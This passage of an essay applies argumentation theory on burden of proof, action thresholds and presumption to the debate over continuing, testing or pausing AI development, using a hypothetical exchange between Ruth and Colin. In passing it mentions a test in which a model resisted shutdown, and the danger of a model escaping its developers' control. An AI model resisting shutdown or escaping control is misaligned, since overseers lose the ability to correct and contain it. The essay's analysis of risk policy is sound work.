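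Walton considers two ways to analyze the dispute over imported drug ingredients, in which a congressman wanted importers to prove that their shipments were safe:

- **Set a special burden at the start.** Decisions that might cause widespread and irreversible harm form a category of their own. Before anyone argues about a particular proposal, the participants agree that its supporters have to meet an especially high standard. They then have to decide which proposals belong in the category.
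- **Treat the burden as the thing to be decided.** The governing question is whether the regulator or the importer should have to prove its case. The participants cannot settle that in advance, since it is what they are discussing. They bring up the danger to patients as an argument against a proposal, and weigh it along with everything else.

Walton concludes that the special category is unnecessary. He argues that no side should start with a heavier burden, even when the public may suffer serious harm, because evidence of that harm will already count strongly against a proposal during the argument.

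This argument makes sense for Ruth and Colin. To put AI in a special category of public dangers, they would first have to agree on how dangerous it is, which is a large part of what they disagree about. The argument is less convincing for a border inspector, who may have hundreds of shipments and no time to deliberate about each. The inspector needs a standing rule, but the people who write it can still begin their own discussion with equal burdens.

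### How the burdens become unequal

One side can still end up with more to prove. Suppose Colin recommends that developers continue unchanged, and Ruth objects that the next models might do irreversible harm. According to Walton, Ruth has to support her objection, but a scintilla of evidence is enough. Colin then has to give evidence that continuing is safe. How strong it has to be depends on three factors:

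- how serious the harm would be
- how likely it is
- what benefits the proposal would bring, such as saving lives

Walton doesn't give a formula for combining these factors, although a calculation of expected gains and losses can provide one. But the factors do explain why a little evidence can require a substantial answer in one case and a short one in another. If Ruth described a far-fetched scenario, Colin might only have to point out why it was far-fetched. If she cited a test in which a current model had resisted being shut down, he would need to say much more, perhaps by showing that developers had fixed the problem or could contain a model that behaved this way.

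A precautionary rule could place a burden of proof on Colin before Ruth had produced any evidence, as long as the harm was possible. On Walton's account, Ruth has to offer an argument first, but one is enough, and people can find at least one argument against almost anything. Keeping weak objections from blocking every proposal therefore depends heavily on considering how likely the harm is.

Ruth can take on the same kind of burden if she recommends a pause. In a discussion of her 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose estimated a roughly 30–40% chance that a successful effort to impose a global pause would lead to tyranny. She thought enforcing the pause would very likely require some form of global government. She put the existential risk from a failure to align AI at only 1–2%.

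Belrose's estimates are not evidence in themselves, but her argument about enforcement deserves an answer, because a permanent tyranny would also be a grave and irreversible harm. A commenter replied that countries had mostly contained the spread of nuclear weapons without creating a world dictatorship. Ruth could make the same reply and also recommend a treaty with inspections that left national governments in charge. She would then have to show that the treaty could work.

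### Does deliberation have a burden of proof at all?

Walton later took a stronger position. In *Speech Acts and Burden of Proof in Computational Models of Deliberation Dialogue*, Walton, Toniolo and Norman (2016) argue that the burden of proof found in persuasion does not apply to deliberation, and that someone whose proposal is criticized may answer but doesn't have to. Godden and Wells show that by 2019 Walton was writing that "there is no burden of proof in deliberation dialogue".

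One argument for this view is that people usually begin deliberating without a position to defend. Another is that suggesting an option does not commit someone to it. Walton and his coauthors also point out that an undefended proposal may turn out to be the best one if the alternatives fail or new information arrives, so they would keep it under consideration.

Godden and Wells agree that people often start without a position, but they argue that suggesting an option involves some commitment. They imagine a group at a conference in East Lansing, Michigan, looking for somewhere to have dinner. John suggests the Hard Rock Cafe. The nearest one is in Chicago, so the others assume he is joking. If he were serious, they would expect him to explain how they could get there and back in time.

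David then suggests the Faculty Club, although the group believes it admits only members, not students. Matt turns out to be a member and can sign the students in as guests, which rescues the proposal. Godden and Wells still think David was wrong to make it as he did, because he had no answer to an obvious objection. He could have said that the club would be a good choice if one of them were a member. That would have been a reasonable suggestion even if Matt had not been there.

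Defenders of Walton's view could say that the group moves into a persuasion dialogue as soon as someone challenges David, so the deliberation itself is still free of burdens. Godden and Wells reply that this only changes what the exchange is called, because somebody still has to answer the challenge, most naturally the person who made the proposal. They seem to be right. Their account also lets a group drop a proposal that looks impossible and bring it back if the facts change.

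Still, it is reasonable not to ask too much of people who are brainstorming, because, as Hitchcock and colleagues observe, whimsical suggestions often lead a group to better ideas. Godden and Wells would allow such suggestions as long as the speaker makes clear that they may not be practical.

### Proposing and recommending

Godden and Wells distinguish between proposing an action and recommending it, to make room for tentative suggestions. Someone who proposes an action says that the group could do it, and has to show that it is possible. Someone who recommends an action says that the group should do it, and has to show that the group ought to.

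An action has to be possible in four senses:

- **Worldly:** the laws of nature and the available technology allow it.
- **Deontic:** the relevant rules permit it.
- **Instrumental:** it is a way to achieve the group's goal or solve its problem.
- **Practical:** the group has the time and other resources it needs.

Suppose the goal is to get the benefits of AI without a catastrophe. People who propose the three policies might have to answer questions like these:

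| Sense | Continue unchanged | Require testing before release | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldly | Can developers build more capable models with the technology they have? | Do tests exist that can detect the dangers? | Can developers stop training more capable models? |
| Deontic | Do the law and developers' own promises allow it? | Who has the authority to require the tests? | Who has the authority to order a pause? |
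| Instrumental | Could it bring the benefits without a catastrophe? | Could the tests catch a dangerous model before it does harm, even if it could do harm before release? | Could people use the time to make AI safer? |
| Practical | Are there enough chips, electricity and money? | Are there enough skilled testers, and will they have access to the models? | Would enough developers and countries take part, and could anyone check? |

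A proposer has to answer reasonable doubts about whether the policy is a live option, but doesn't have to answer every question in advance or prove that the policy will succeed. The people deliberating decide what counts as a good enough answer. All three policies could meet this burden, at least in some form, although a worldwide pause starting tomorrow would probably fail on practical grounds.

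Someone who recommends an action has to do more than someone who only proposes it. If Ruth recommends a pause, she has to explain why she would choose it over testing, because Colin's objection that testing would be better could defeat her recommendation. He could not dismiss a mere proposal that way. Ruth also has to meet all the requirements for a proposal, because it makes no sense to say that people should do something they cannot do.

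People often mix up the two kinds of objection. In the same discussion, a commenter asked Belrose whether she opposed international limits on large models because they were impossible or because she didn't want them. She answered that she thought an effective global pause was unlikely, and that it would be a bad idea even if it could work. Ruth could answer Belrose's first objection by explaining how countries could reach and enforce an agreement, but she would still have to answer the second.

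"Impossible" can also mean "very unlikely". Another commenter argued that Saudi Arabia could stop producing oil within ten years but almost certainly would not. He thought a worldwide AI pause was unrealistic in the same way, and said no country had given up such a useful and powerful technology in the last 150 years. The commenter who had questioned Belrose mentioned the bans on human cloning and on CFCs, chemicals with a huge range of uses that the world had to replace with more expensive ones. He admitted neither was a perfect comparison.

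Whether a pause is practical also depends on who is deciding. A company can pause its own training, and a government may be able to impose a pause in its own country. Neither can bring about a worldwide pause alone, but either could try to negotiate one. Ruth should therefore say whose action she is recommending, and her opponents should judge that action. If she wants a government to start talks, it can do so even if a treaty is unlikely, though the talks may then be a poor use of its time.

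### Continuing is also a recommendation

Colin may feel that he has less to prove than Ruth because he isn't asking anyone to change anything. Walton's distinction between two kinds of persuasion dialogue helps to show when Colin is right. In a *dissent*, one person defends a claim and the other only has to cast doubt on it. In a *dispute*, both have a claim to defend. An atheist who argues with a believer is in a dispute, while an agnostic who questions the believer's arguments is in a dissent.

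Ruth and Colin are discussing what to do about the next generation of models. If Colin wants developers to carry on, he is giving an answer to that question, and he has to explain why it is better than testing or pausing. If he has no opinion, he should be as doubtful about continuing as about the other options. He could act like the agnostic if they were discussing only whether Ruth's case for a pause was convincing.

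Colin might reply that any change needs a special justification. Walton discusses this argument using a Rhode Island debate over no-fault car insurance, under which drivers claim from their own insurer no matter who caused the accident. Supporters said the new system would lower insurance rates, while opponents doubted this and wanted to keep the existing system. Walton imagines a version of the debate in which each side keeps telling the other to prove its claim about rates, and neither makes progress.

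A possible reason to expect more from the supporters is that a system that was only slightly better might not be worth the trouble of introducing. Walton points out that this is just an argument about the cost of changing. Suppose the new system would save drivers $5 million. The state should change if introducing it costs $2 million, but not if it costs $8 million. Once the comparison includes the cost of changing, demanding an extra margin because of that cost would count it twice.

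The same goes for AI. Ruth has to weigh the possibility that a pause could disrupt companies' plans and delay useful products, and Colin has to weigh the harm that might come from continuing. Keeping the status quo may be the better choice, but only if the reasons for it are good enough.

### Today's AI or today's pace?

Another reason to favor the status quo is that people should do nothing while they are in doubt. The legal scholar John Henry Wigmore thought that doubt keeps people from acting until they are convinced. In his example, a man finds a purse on a crowded sidewalk and a stranger claims it. The finder asks for proof, keeps the purse while he is unsure, and hands it over once the stranger describes exactly what is in it.

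Inaction is easy to identify in the case of the man with the purse, but much harder to identify for AI. Colin could say that the status quo is the present pace of development, because developers are already building more capable models every year and a pause would interrupt them. Ruth could say that it is the AI that exists now, because people are already using today's models and training a more powerful one would change the situation.

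Other people also use the status quo to mean either the current level of AI or the current course of development. *We're not ready* describes a pause as a halt to general improvements in AI beyond the current state of the art, along with limits on building more hardware, which makes today's AI the baseline. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* cites polling in which 64% of people agreed with the call to prohibit superintelligence and 5% supported the status quo, meaning the present course of development. *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* criticizes people who treat the arrival of artificial general intelligence as certain and discuss only when it will come and how to manage it. If its arrival is certain, not building it isn't an option, but whether developers build it depends partly on the decisions that people are deliberating about.

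Both descriptions of the status quo are accurate. A driver in fog can keep either the car's speed or its position the same, but not both. The driver can't decide whether to brake just by noting that one of them would stay the same.

The usual reasons for trusting the status quo also support different conclusions. One is that people have experience with it. They have used today's models widely and know some of their faults, but nobody has used the next generation, which favors staying with today's AI. Another is that people have planned around the status quo. Companies have bought chips and hired staff because they expect to build better models, which favors keeping up the current pace of development.

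Colin can also point out that developers have released several generations of models at this pace without a catastrophe. This is some evidence that the next release will go well too. The evidence is weaker if the next models will have dangerous abilities that earlier ones lacked, so he and Ruth would need to discuss how large the next step is likely to be. They can do that without first agreeing on which status quo is the real one.

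The present pace does have one practical advantage, because it will probably continue if nobody reaches a decision. Colin could get what he wants by asking for more evidence until the new models are finished. Walton notes that a group always has to balance the value of more information against the drawbacks of deciding late. Before they go any further, Ruth could therefore ask for a deadline for deciding and an agreement on what developers should do until then.

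## How probable a danger must be before acting is justified

Suppose Ruth and Colin reach their deadline with the same rough estimate, a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. Colin says 2% is far from proof. Ruth says nobody would board a plane with a 2% chance of crashing. They know from Walton which factors matter (how serious the harm is, how likely it is and what the plan would achieve), but not how likely the harm must be to justify acting.

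People need to settle how probable a danger must be only when they have something to decide. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argued in 2007 that a court makes a practical decision, so it needs a threshold for the evidence to meet, such as proof beyond reasonable doubt. People discussing whether a claim is true often only want to adjust how confident they are in it.

Hahn and Oaksford thought that theorists had been too quick to apply legal burdens of proof to ordinary argument. Walton and Macagno (2010), in *Burdens of Persuasion and Proof in Everyday Argumentation*, use an example from Wigmore to defend the comparison. A property owner wants someone to invest in his property, and a third person opposes the investment. The owner has to persuade the investor "up to the point of action". If the investor stays in doubt, the third person wins, even without offering an argument.

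An argument outside court can also have a burden of proof, much like a court's, when it ends in a decision such as whether to invest. An investor doesn't have to be certain of a profit, and how confident they should be depends on what the investment costs and what it might return. Likewise, how confident we should be that AI is dangerous before acting depends on what the measures would cost and how much harm they might prevent.

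### Calculating an action threshold

An action threshold is the lowest probability of harm at which a given measure is worth its cost. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if nobody takes the measure, and *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens. The measure costs *C* and removes a fraction *e* of the expected loss. Without the measure, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, people pay *C* and still face an expected loss of (1 − *e*)*pL*. The measure is worth taking if the second total is smaller:

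*C* + (1 − *e*)*pL* < *pL*

*C* < *epL*

*p* > *C* / (*eL*)

Here are three measures with invented numbers. The loss *L* is 500, in the same units as the costs.

| Measure | Cost (*C*) | Fraction of loss removed (*e*) | Action threshold | Net gain if *p* = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap monitoring | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.1% | 0.19 |
| Testing before release | 1 | 0.2 | 1% | 1 |
| A long halt | 40 | 0.5 | 16% | −35 |

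At a 2% chance of catastrophe, monitoring and testing are worth doing and the halt isn't, although the evidence about AI is the same in every row. Colin can therefore support the tests while still thinking there will probably be no catastrophe, and Ruth can oppose the halt even if she finds 2% alarming.

People can also disagree widely about the probability of danger and still agree about a measure. In the experiment with skeptics and worriers, the median skeptic ended with an estimate of 0.12% and the median concerned participant with 20%. With this section's invented numbers, both would support monitoring, and their disagreement would matter only for testing and the halt. A researcher quoted on Gary Marcus's blog recommends working out the decision thresholds first, because people in policy discussions care about the probability of doom mainly to make particular decisions.

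A measure that passes its threshold is better than doing nothing, but it may not be the best choice. At a probability of 20%, the halt would gain 10 units and testing would gain 19. If the company can do only one of them, the halt becomes the better choice at 26%, where its extra benefit covers its extra cost of 39 units. Ruth's recommendation has to be better than the alternatives, so she needs a probability of at least 26%.

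In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) tries to put realistic numbers into a calculation of this kind. He starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. His main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over a decade, which unlimited spending could cut by half and spending one year's GDP would cut by a quarter. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade.

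If the risk is 0.1% and everything else stays the same, the best amount to spend is zero. In Jones's simplified formula, spending anything is worthwhile only if the risk is above about a third of 1%. He also ran the calculation 10 million times with different assumptions, including risks anywhere from zero to 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP across all runs, but was zero in about a third of them.

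The weakest part of this calculation is the estimate of how effective the spending would be. Jones chose a wide range of values for it because nobody has measured how much safety a given amount of money buys. He also assumes that developers will build advanced AI, so his results support spending on safety but don't show that a halt would be worthwhile.

### Waiting for better evidence

Besides acting now or never acting, Ruth and Colin could wait until they know more. Suppose their credence in a catastrophe is 20%, so a halt now would gain 10 units. A year-long study has a one-in-three chance of raising their credence to 40% and a two-in-three chance of lowering it to 10%. If they wait, they will call for a halt only if their credence rises, when a halt would gain 60 units. A one-in-three chance of gaining 60 is worth 20, so waiting is better than halting now, which would gain 10.

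That assumes the halt would work just as well a year later. It might not, because developers could release a dangerous model in the meantime, or so many companies could learn to build one that a halt would be hard to enforce. If a halt now would remove 50% of the loss but a halt in a year would remove less than 35%, Ruth and Colin should call for the halt now.

Waiting for the study is also pointless if its result cannot change the decision. If their credence were 2% and the study could move it only to 1.5% or 3%, they would support testing and oppose the halt either way. They might still want the study for other reasons, but they shouldn't delay the tests for it.

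"Let's wait for the evidence" can mean delaying either a safety measure or the technology itself. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that it can be best to adopt a transformative technology later if its harm is irreversible. People who delay can still adopt the technology after more study, but an extinction would be permanent. *Radical Optionality*, from the Institute for Law & AI, makes a related case for keeping options open. It assumes that transformative AI could well arrive within ten years and that its capabilities, benefits and risks are deeply uncertain. In the study's example, a cheap measure that kept a later halt at least 35% effective would let Ruth and Colin wait without giving up much.

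### What Price's low bar is for

The philosopher Huw Price thinks people often demand far too much evidence before they take a catastrophic risk seriously. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2024), he argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The threshold formula implies the same for any particular measure, since doubling *L* halves the threshold.

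Price's example is the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in its booster rockets, warned that launching in freezing weather was too dangerous. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. The shuttle exploded and killed its crew of seven. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100.

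Price's main target is a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering" and said that the image of an all-powerful AI helps technology companies attract investment and avoid regulation. Price replies that wrongly dismissing such a risk could do so much harm that anyone who dismisses it needs an exceptionally strong case. He thinks *Nature* could not have had the expertise to make one.

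"Taking a risk seriously" could mean believing it is real, investigating it or acting to reduce it. Price's argument doesn't support a low bar for belief, because the harm a mistake would cause is not evidence about AI. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. A doctor can keep a patient in for tests without believing the patient is having a heart attack. Price says he isn't taking a side on whether the warnings are correct.

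His argument works best for investigation, which usually takes few resources and can improve a later decision that takes far more. It also applies to the editorial, because telling people to stop talking about a risk is recommending an action. *Nature* therefore had a practical burden to meet. Its defenders could say that attention is limited and that talk of doomsday draws it away from the harm AI is doing now. That loss of attention would count toward *C*. Price answers that governments have to deal with both kinds of risk anyway and would do better to study them together. If he is right, the loss is small.

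How probable a danger must be to justify acting depends on the action. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could destroy humanity. But an acceptable level of risk doesn't determine which measures are worth taking. If the chance of catastrophe were one in 10 million and *L* were 500, the testing in the table would prevent an expected loss of 0.00001 units at a cost of 1. *L* would have to be 100,000 times larger for testing to break even. Some people think human extinction would be at least that bad, because it would prevent all future lives.

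### Tiny chances of enormous harms

A loss that large can justify almost any precaution. Price imagines NASA's complaint in a stronger form, "When do you want us to launch – never?" Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises to come back with a fabulous reward. However little the victim believes the promise, the stranger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Likewise, the threshold *C*/(*eL*) approaches zero as *L* grows, so a large enough loss would justify even an absurdly expensive measure against an absurdly unlikely harm.

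Price accepts that this worry is reasonable and says decision makers will have to rely on experts to sort out the cases. He adds that it doesn't apply to AI at present, because the probabilities people give for disaster are far from tiny. That is a good answer for someone who accepts a figure of a few percent, but a skeptic who puts the chance at one in a million will still have the worry.

*Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) offers a more general safeguard, which is that before acting on a huge expected loss, people need a lower bound on its probability, an upper bound on its impact, and a search for other hypotheses whose expected impact is as large or larger. The search matters because remote possibilities can support opposite decisions. For example, there is a tiny chance that a halt would prevent the discovery that saves humanity from an asteroid or a plague.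 Someone who counts only the remote harms of going ahead will always decide to stop.

Jones puts a limit on *L* by counting only people alive today, and still finds that a 1% risk justifies a great deal of spending. Because this loss is large but limited, a 0.1% risk can fall below the threshold. Growiec and Prettner get a different result in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). In one of their cases, the long-run risk of extinction seems almost negligible, yet a planner acting for society would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid it, especially if the planner cared a lot about the future and expected AI to bring fast economic growth.

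The case for spending heavily on AI safety can be made without counting trillions of future people, but it then requires a probability of disaster that isn't tiny. Critics doubt that anyone can estimate that probability reliably.

### Can anyone estimate the probability?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this criticism in 2024 on their blog, AI as Normal Technology. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways in which a forecaster could justify an estimate to a skeptic:

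- **From past cases.** Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. No past events are similar enough to human extinction caused by AI.
- **From a theory.** Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI and the governance of AI will develop.
- **From judgment.** Forecasters can simply give the number that seems right to them, but their numbers vary enormously. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Three-quarters of superforecasters said 1% or less.

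A good track record wouldn't settle who is right, because someone who always exaggerates very small risks could still have an excellent one. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better.

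*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, concedes that there is no standard method for calculating the probability of doom. Price answers that decision makers often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from expert judgment. When they must choose, doing nothing is one of the options, and they need some view of the risk to compare it with the others.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development. They argue, partly on political grounds, that a government has to be able to justify limits on freedom to the people affected, and they think a forecaster's hunch is a poor justification. They say in a footnote that "the burden of evidence is thus asymmetric", because people are using high estimates of the risk to argue for restrictions.

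This is a practical burden, and a reasonable one to place on someone who recommends restrictions. But requiring a restriction to help even if the risk is negligible is very demanding, because it amounts to setting *p* close to zero. Even if everyone agreed that the chance of catastrophe was 5%, the testing in the table would not meet that requirement unless it also brought some other benefit. If nobody knows the probability, there is no better reason to plan for zero than for 5%.

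Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader of the essay asked whether uncertainty "cuts both ways", and how they could be confident of this claim if such risks were so hard to estimate. The reader suggested that policies should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor could have reasons for their claim that don't depend on forecasts of extinction, but they would have to defend it to the same standard they set for their opponents.

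Another reader raised a problem that would remain even if forecasters were excellent. The *p* in the threshold formula has to be the probability without the measure, but many published estimates include whatever precautions the forecaster expects. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, governments would probably try to deflect it, and a forecaster who expected them to succeed would give a low probability of extinction. It would be absurd to cancel the mission for that reason. The reader thought that AI has no clear baseline without precautions, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway. Ruth and Colin can at least ask the narrower question of how likely a catastrophe is if the company skips these particular tests.

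*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes six claims by Narayanan and Kapoor, including the claim that some AI risks are too speculative to count. The disagreement is partly over how to respond to a risk before anyone can measure it, and that decision may not require a precise probability.

### Deciding with a range of probabilities

Suppose Ruth and Colin give up on a single number and agree only that the chance of catastrophe is between 0.5% and 10%. Monitoring is justified because its threshold of 0.1% is below the whole range, and the halt is not, because its threshold of 16% is above it. Only testing remains in dispute, because its threshold of 1% falls within the range. They could look for a cheaper or more effective test, since either would lower the threshold. If the test cost 0.4 instead of 1, its threshold would be 0.4%, and they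 could adopt it without agreeing any further about the risk.

Ruth can sometimes make a decision even if she has only a range of probabilities. If she thinks the chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be zero or 4%, her credence in one is 2%, and she can use that figure in the formula if she has to choose now. The decision is harder if she has no idea how to weigh the two ends of the range. She could use the high end to be cautious about AI, or the low end to be cautious about imposing burdens on people. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice is close to using the low end, and Price's is close to using the high end. Neither choice follows from the evidence about AI, so each needs a separate argument.

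Human opinion still varies widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, from November 2026, notes that answers to a survey of AI researchers ran from 0% to 100%. It also reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the same question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a range entirely between the invented thresholds for testing and the halt. But language models learn from much of the same text, so their agreement may reflect what people have written about AI more than how dangerous it is.

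### When the measure could do harm

A measure against AI risk can do serious harm of its own, which has to be added to its cost *C*. If a halt has a probability *q* of causing a further harm *H*, the threshold becomes (*C* + *qH*)/(*eL*). Belrose thought there was at least a 30% chance that a successful effort to impose a global pause would lead to tyranny. If tyranny were half as bad as the catastrophe, *H* would be 250, and a 30% chance of it would raise the threshold for the halt from 16% to 46%. Her argument is no reason to reject monitoring and testing, because their thresholds would not change.

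A halt could also cost lives by delaying medical progress. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to draw attention to existential risk, points out that 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average, and that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 by curing diseases and reversing aging. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

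(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the cutoff would be 33%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for a delay in which safety improves, the best delay is usually no more than a few years, though it can be much longer if the risk is very high and safety research is slow. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

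The statistician Olle Häggström was appalled by Bostrom's paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it ignores future generations, which Bostrom openly leaves for later work. He also thinks that most people would reject a large risk of extinction in exchange for a very long life, and that nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's first calculation does have the strange consequence that a 3% chance of living 1,400 years counts as better than 40 years for certain, because it is worth 42 years on average, even though it means a 97% chance that everyone dies. His later models give less weight to very long lives, but he still finds that high risks are often worth accepting.

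Häggström's objections raise the estimated loss from a catastrophe, so a lower probability of catastrophe would justify a halt. Bostrom's argument has the opposite effect because it raises the estimated loss from the halt itself. With *L* = 500 and *e* = 0.5, no probability of catastrophe could justify a halt that caused a loss of more than 250, because the halt would do more harm than it could prevent. Colin could therefore oppose a halt even if he thought AI was extremely dangerous.

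Kapoor and Narayanan's more recent argument, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), also depends less on the probability of catastrophe. They say a measure needs a stronger justification if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies that are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal processes of government. They think strict limits on access to powerful AI would be very costly and would gain only a few months, because models that anyone can download are close behind the best ones. In the formula, this means that *C* is high and *e* is low.

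Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend money on making society harder to attack, for example by securing hospitals' computers and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They are much less critical of testing before release, which they say could give defenders time to prepare if governments did it well. Ruth could agree with all of this and still want a halt because a model might escape its developers' control. Kapoor and Narayanan are writing about people who misuse AI, and a secure hospital network may be little help against an escaped model. Ruth and Colin would need a separate estimate of what a halt could achieve against that danger.

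## Acting as if AI is dangerous without believing it

If Colin thinks the chance of catastrophe is 2%, he can consistently want the company to test its new models while expecting no catastrophe. People often have good reason to act as if a claim were true when they don't believe it. Ruth objects that if he wants testers to check whether a model could help somebody build a weapon, he must think it is dangerous. Colin answers that he is only being careful.

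### Practical and cognitive presumptions

In the 1980s the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit studied the rules behind presumptions. *Dr Livingstone, I Presume?* (Engel, 2021) explains her account of these rules, under which people who are given one fact should proceed as if some other claim were true until they have sufficient reason to believe it isn't. The law may presume, for example, that someone who has been missing for seven years is dead, so that the heirs can inherit. Ullmann-Margalit wrote that such rules are "concerned not so much with ascertaining the facts as with proceeding on them".

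The presumption of death is a *practical presumption*. People adopt it for a purpose other than truth, when the evidence is inconclusive and a decision cannot wait. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher also described *cognitive presumptions*, which people adopt to learn things. They trust their eyes, their memory and what others tell them unless they have a particular reason for doubt. When a question has several competing answers, they presume the most plausible one.

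Bodlović (2019), in *What determines the strength of practical and cognitive presumptions?*, argues that the differences go beyond purpose:

| | Practical presumption | Cognitive presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To reach a decision despite uncertainty | To give an inquiry something to start from |
| Grounds | One mistake would cost more than the other | The claim is more plausible than its rivals |
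| Strength | How much evidence a challenger needs to rebut it | How plausible the claim is |
| Effect of showing that the evidence was unreliable | The presumption may survive | The presumption gets weaker or fails |

Elsewhere he illustrates the differences with an umbrella and a cat. Anne and Jim are about to leave home on a cloudy winter day. Anne looks out of the window and puts the chance of rain at about half, and a weather website agrees. She has no more reason to believe that it will rain than that it won't. But carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a slight nuisance, while getting soaked could make her ill, so she presumes that it will rain and takes the umbrella.

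Andy looks up into a tree and sees a cat that looks exactly like his own. Jane, a radical skeptic, says his eyes could be deceiving him. If he suspended judgment for that reason alone, he would have to suspend it about everything he sees. He presumes that his cat is in the tree, and Jane has to give a more specific reason if she wants him to reconsider.

Now suppose Jim discovers that the website is predicting a 50% chance of rain everywhere in the world as an April Fool's joke. The forecast is worthless, but Anne's own estimate is still about half, so she should still take the umbrella. Jane tells Andy that the neighbor has an identical cat. If Andy's cat is in that tree only about half the time, he should stop presuming that the cat is his. Jim and Jane have both shown that a piece of evidence was unreliable, without showing that the claim was false. Andy's presumption depended on that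 evidence, but Anne's depended on her uncertainty about the rain, which remains.

The strength of a practical presumption depends on the importance of what it protects. The presumption of innocence, for example, is harder to rebut than the presumption that a defendant was sane. A cognitive presumption can lose strength even if its rival gets no easier to prove. In another of Bodlović's examples, you see a man walking a dog and know he is either Smith or his twin brother, Jones. A bartender calls him "that dog lover Smith", so you presume he is Smith. Then somebody mentions that Jones loves dogs too. You now have less reason to think the man is Smith, but no new evidence that he is Jones.

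Some philosophers doubt that cognitive presumptions should be called presumptions at all. Bodlović (2020), in *On Presumptions, Burdens of Proof, and Explanations*, notes that David Godden reserves the word "presumption" for practical ones. A cognitive presumption may just be a well-supported but revisable belief. The distinction is still useful for AI, because "presumably, this model is dangerous" can mean either that danger is the most plausible reading of the evidence or that it is the safer assumption to act on. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other.

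Bodlović thinks Anne should leave the umbrella at home if rain becomes unlikely enough. How unlikely it has to be depends on how much worse getting soaked would be than carrying an umbrella. If it would be 20 times as bad, her action threshold is 5%. At a 10% chance of rain she should take the umbrella, even though she would believe that the day will stay dry.

Anne could compare the expected losses without invoking a presumption. But a company, like the border inspector with hundreds of shipments, may want a standing rule for unclear cases. It can then use the comparison to judge whether the rule is good.

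### Belief and acceptance

L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) distinguishes belief, an involuntary feeling that something is true, from acceptance, a policy that people can choose. Someone who doesn't believe that it will rain can still *accept* that it will, by taking it as a premise when deciding what to do. Cohen asks whether a jury's verdict should state what the jurors believe or what they accept.

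Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another. Suppose Anne has seedlings that will die if they get no water today, and the chance of rain is 50%. She should water them and then take her umbrella when she goes out. While gardening, she accepts that the day will be dry, and while dressing to go out, she accepts that it will be wet. She isn't contradicting herself, because she believes throughout that the chance of rain is 50%. She isn't pretending either, because she relies on each claim when she acts.

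Colin can do the same with AI. He can accept that the company's next model could help someone build a weapon when the company is choosing safeguards, but decline to accept it when the company is considering a long halt, because a mistaken halt would be far worse than a mistaken safeguard. Ruth may disagree about how bad each mistake would be, but treating the claim differently in the two decisions isn't enough to show that he is inconsistent.

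The consequences of a mistake are a reason to accept a claim, but they are not evidence for it. According to one psychological theory, how much evidence people require before they believe something depends on how bad it would be for them to be wrong. Lynch argues in *The pragmatic hypothesis testing theory of self-deception and the belief/acceptance distinction* that this theory probably describes acceptance rather than belief.

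Ruth might still object that someone who acts on a claim for years and spends money on it must believe it to some degree. Engel observes that it would be odd to say "I presume that P, but I do not believe it".

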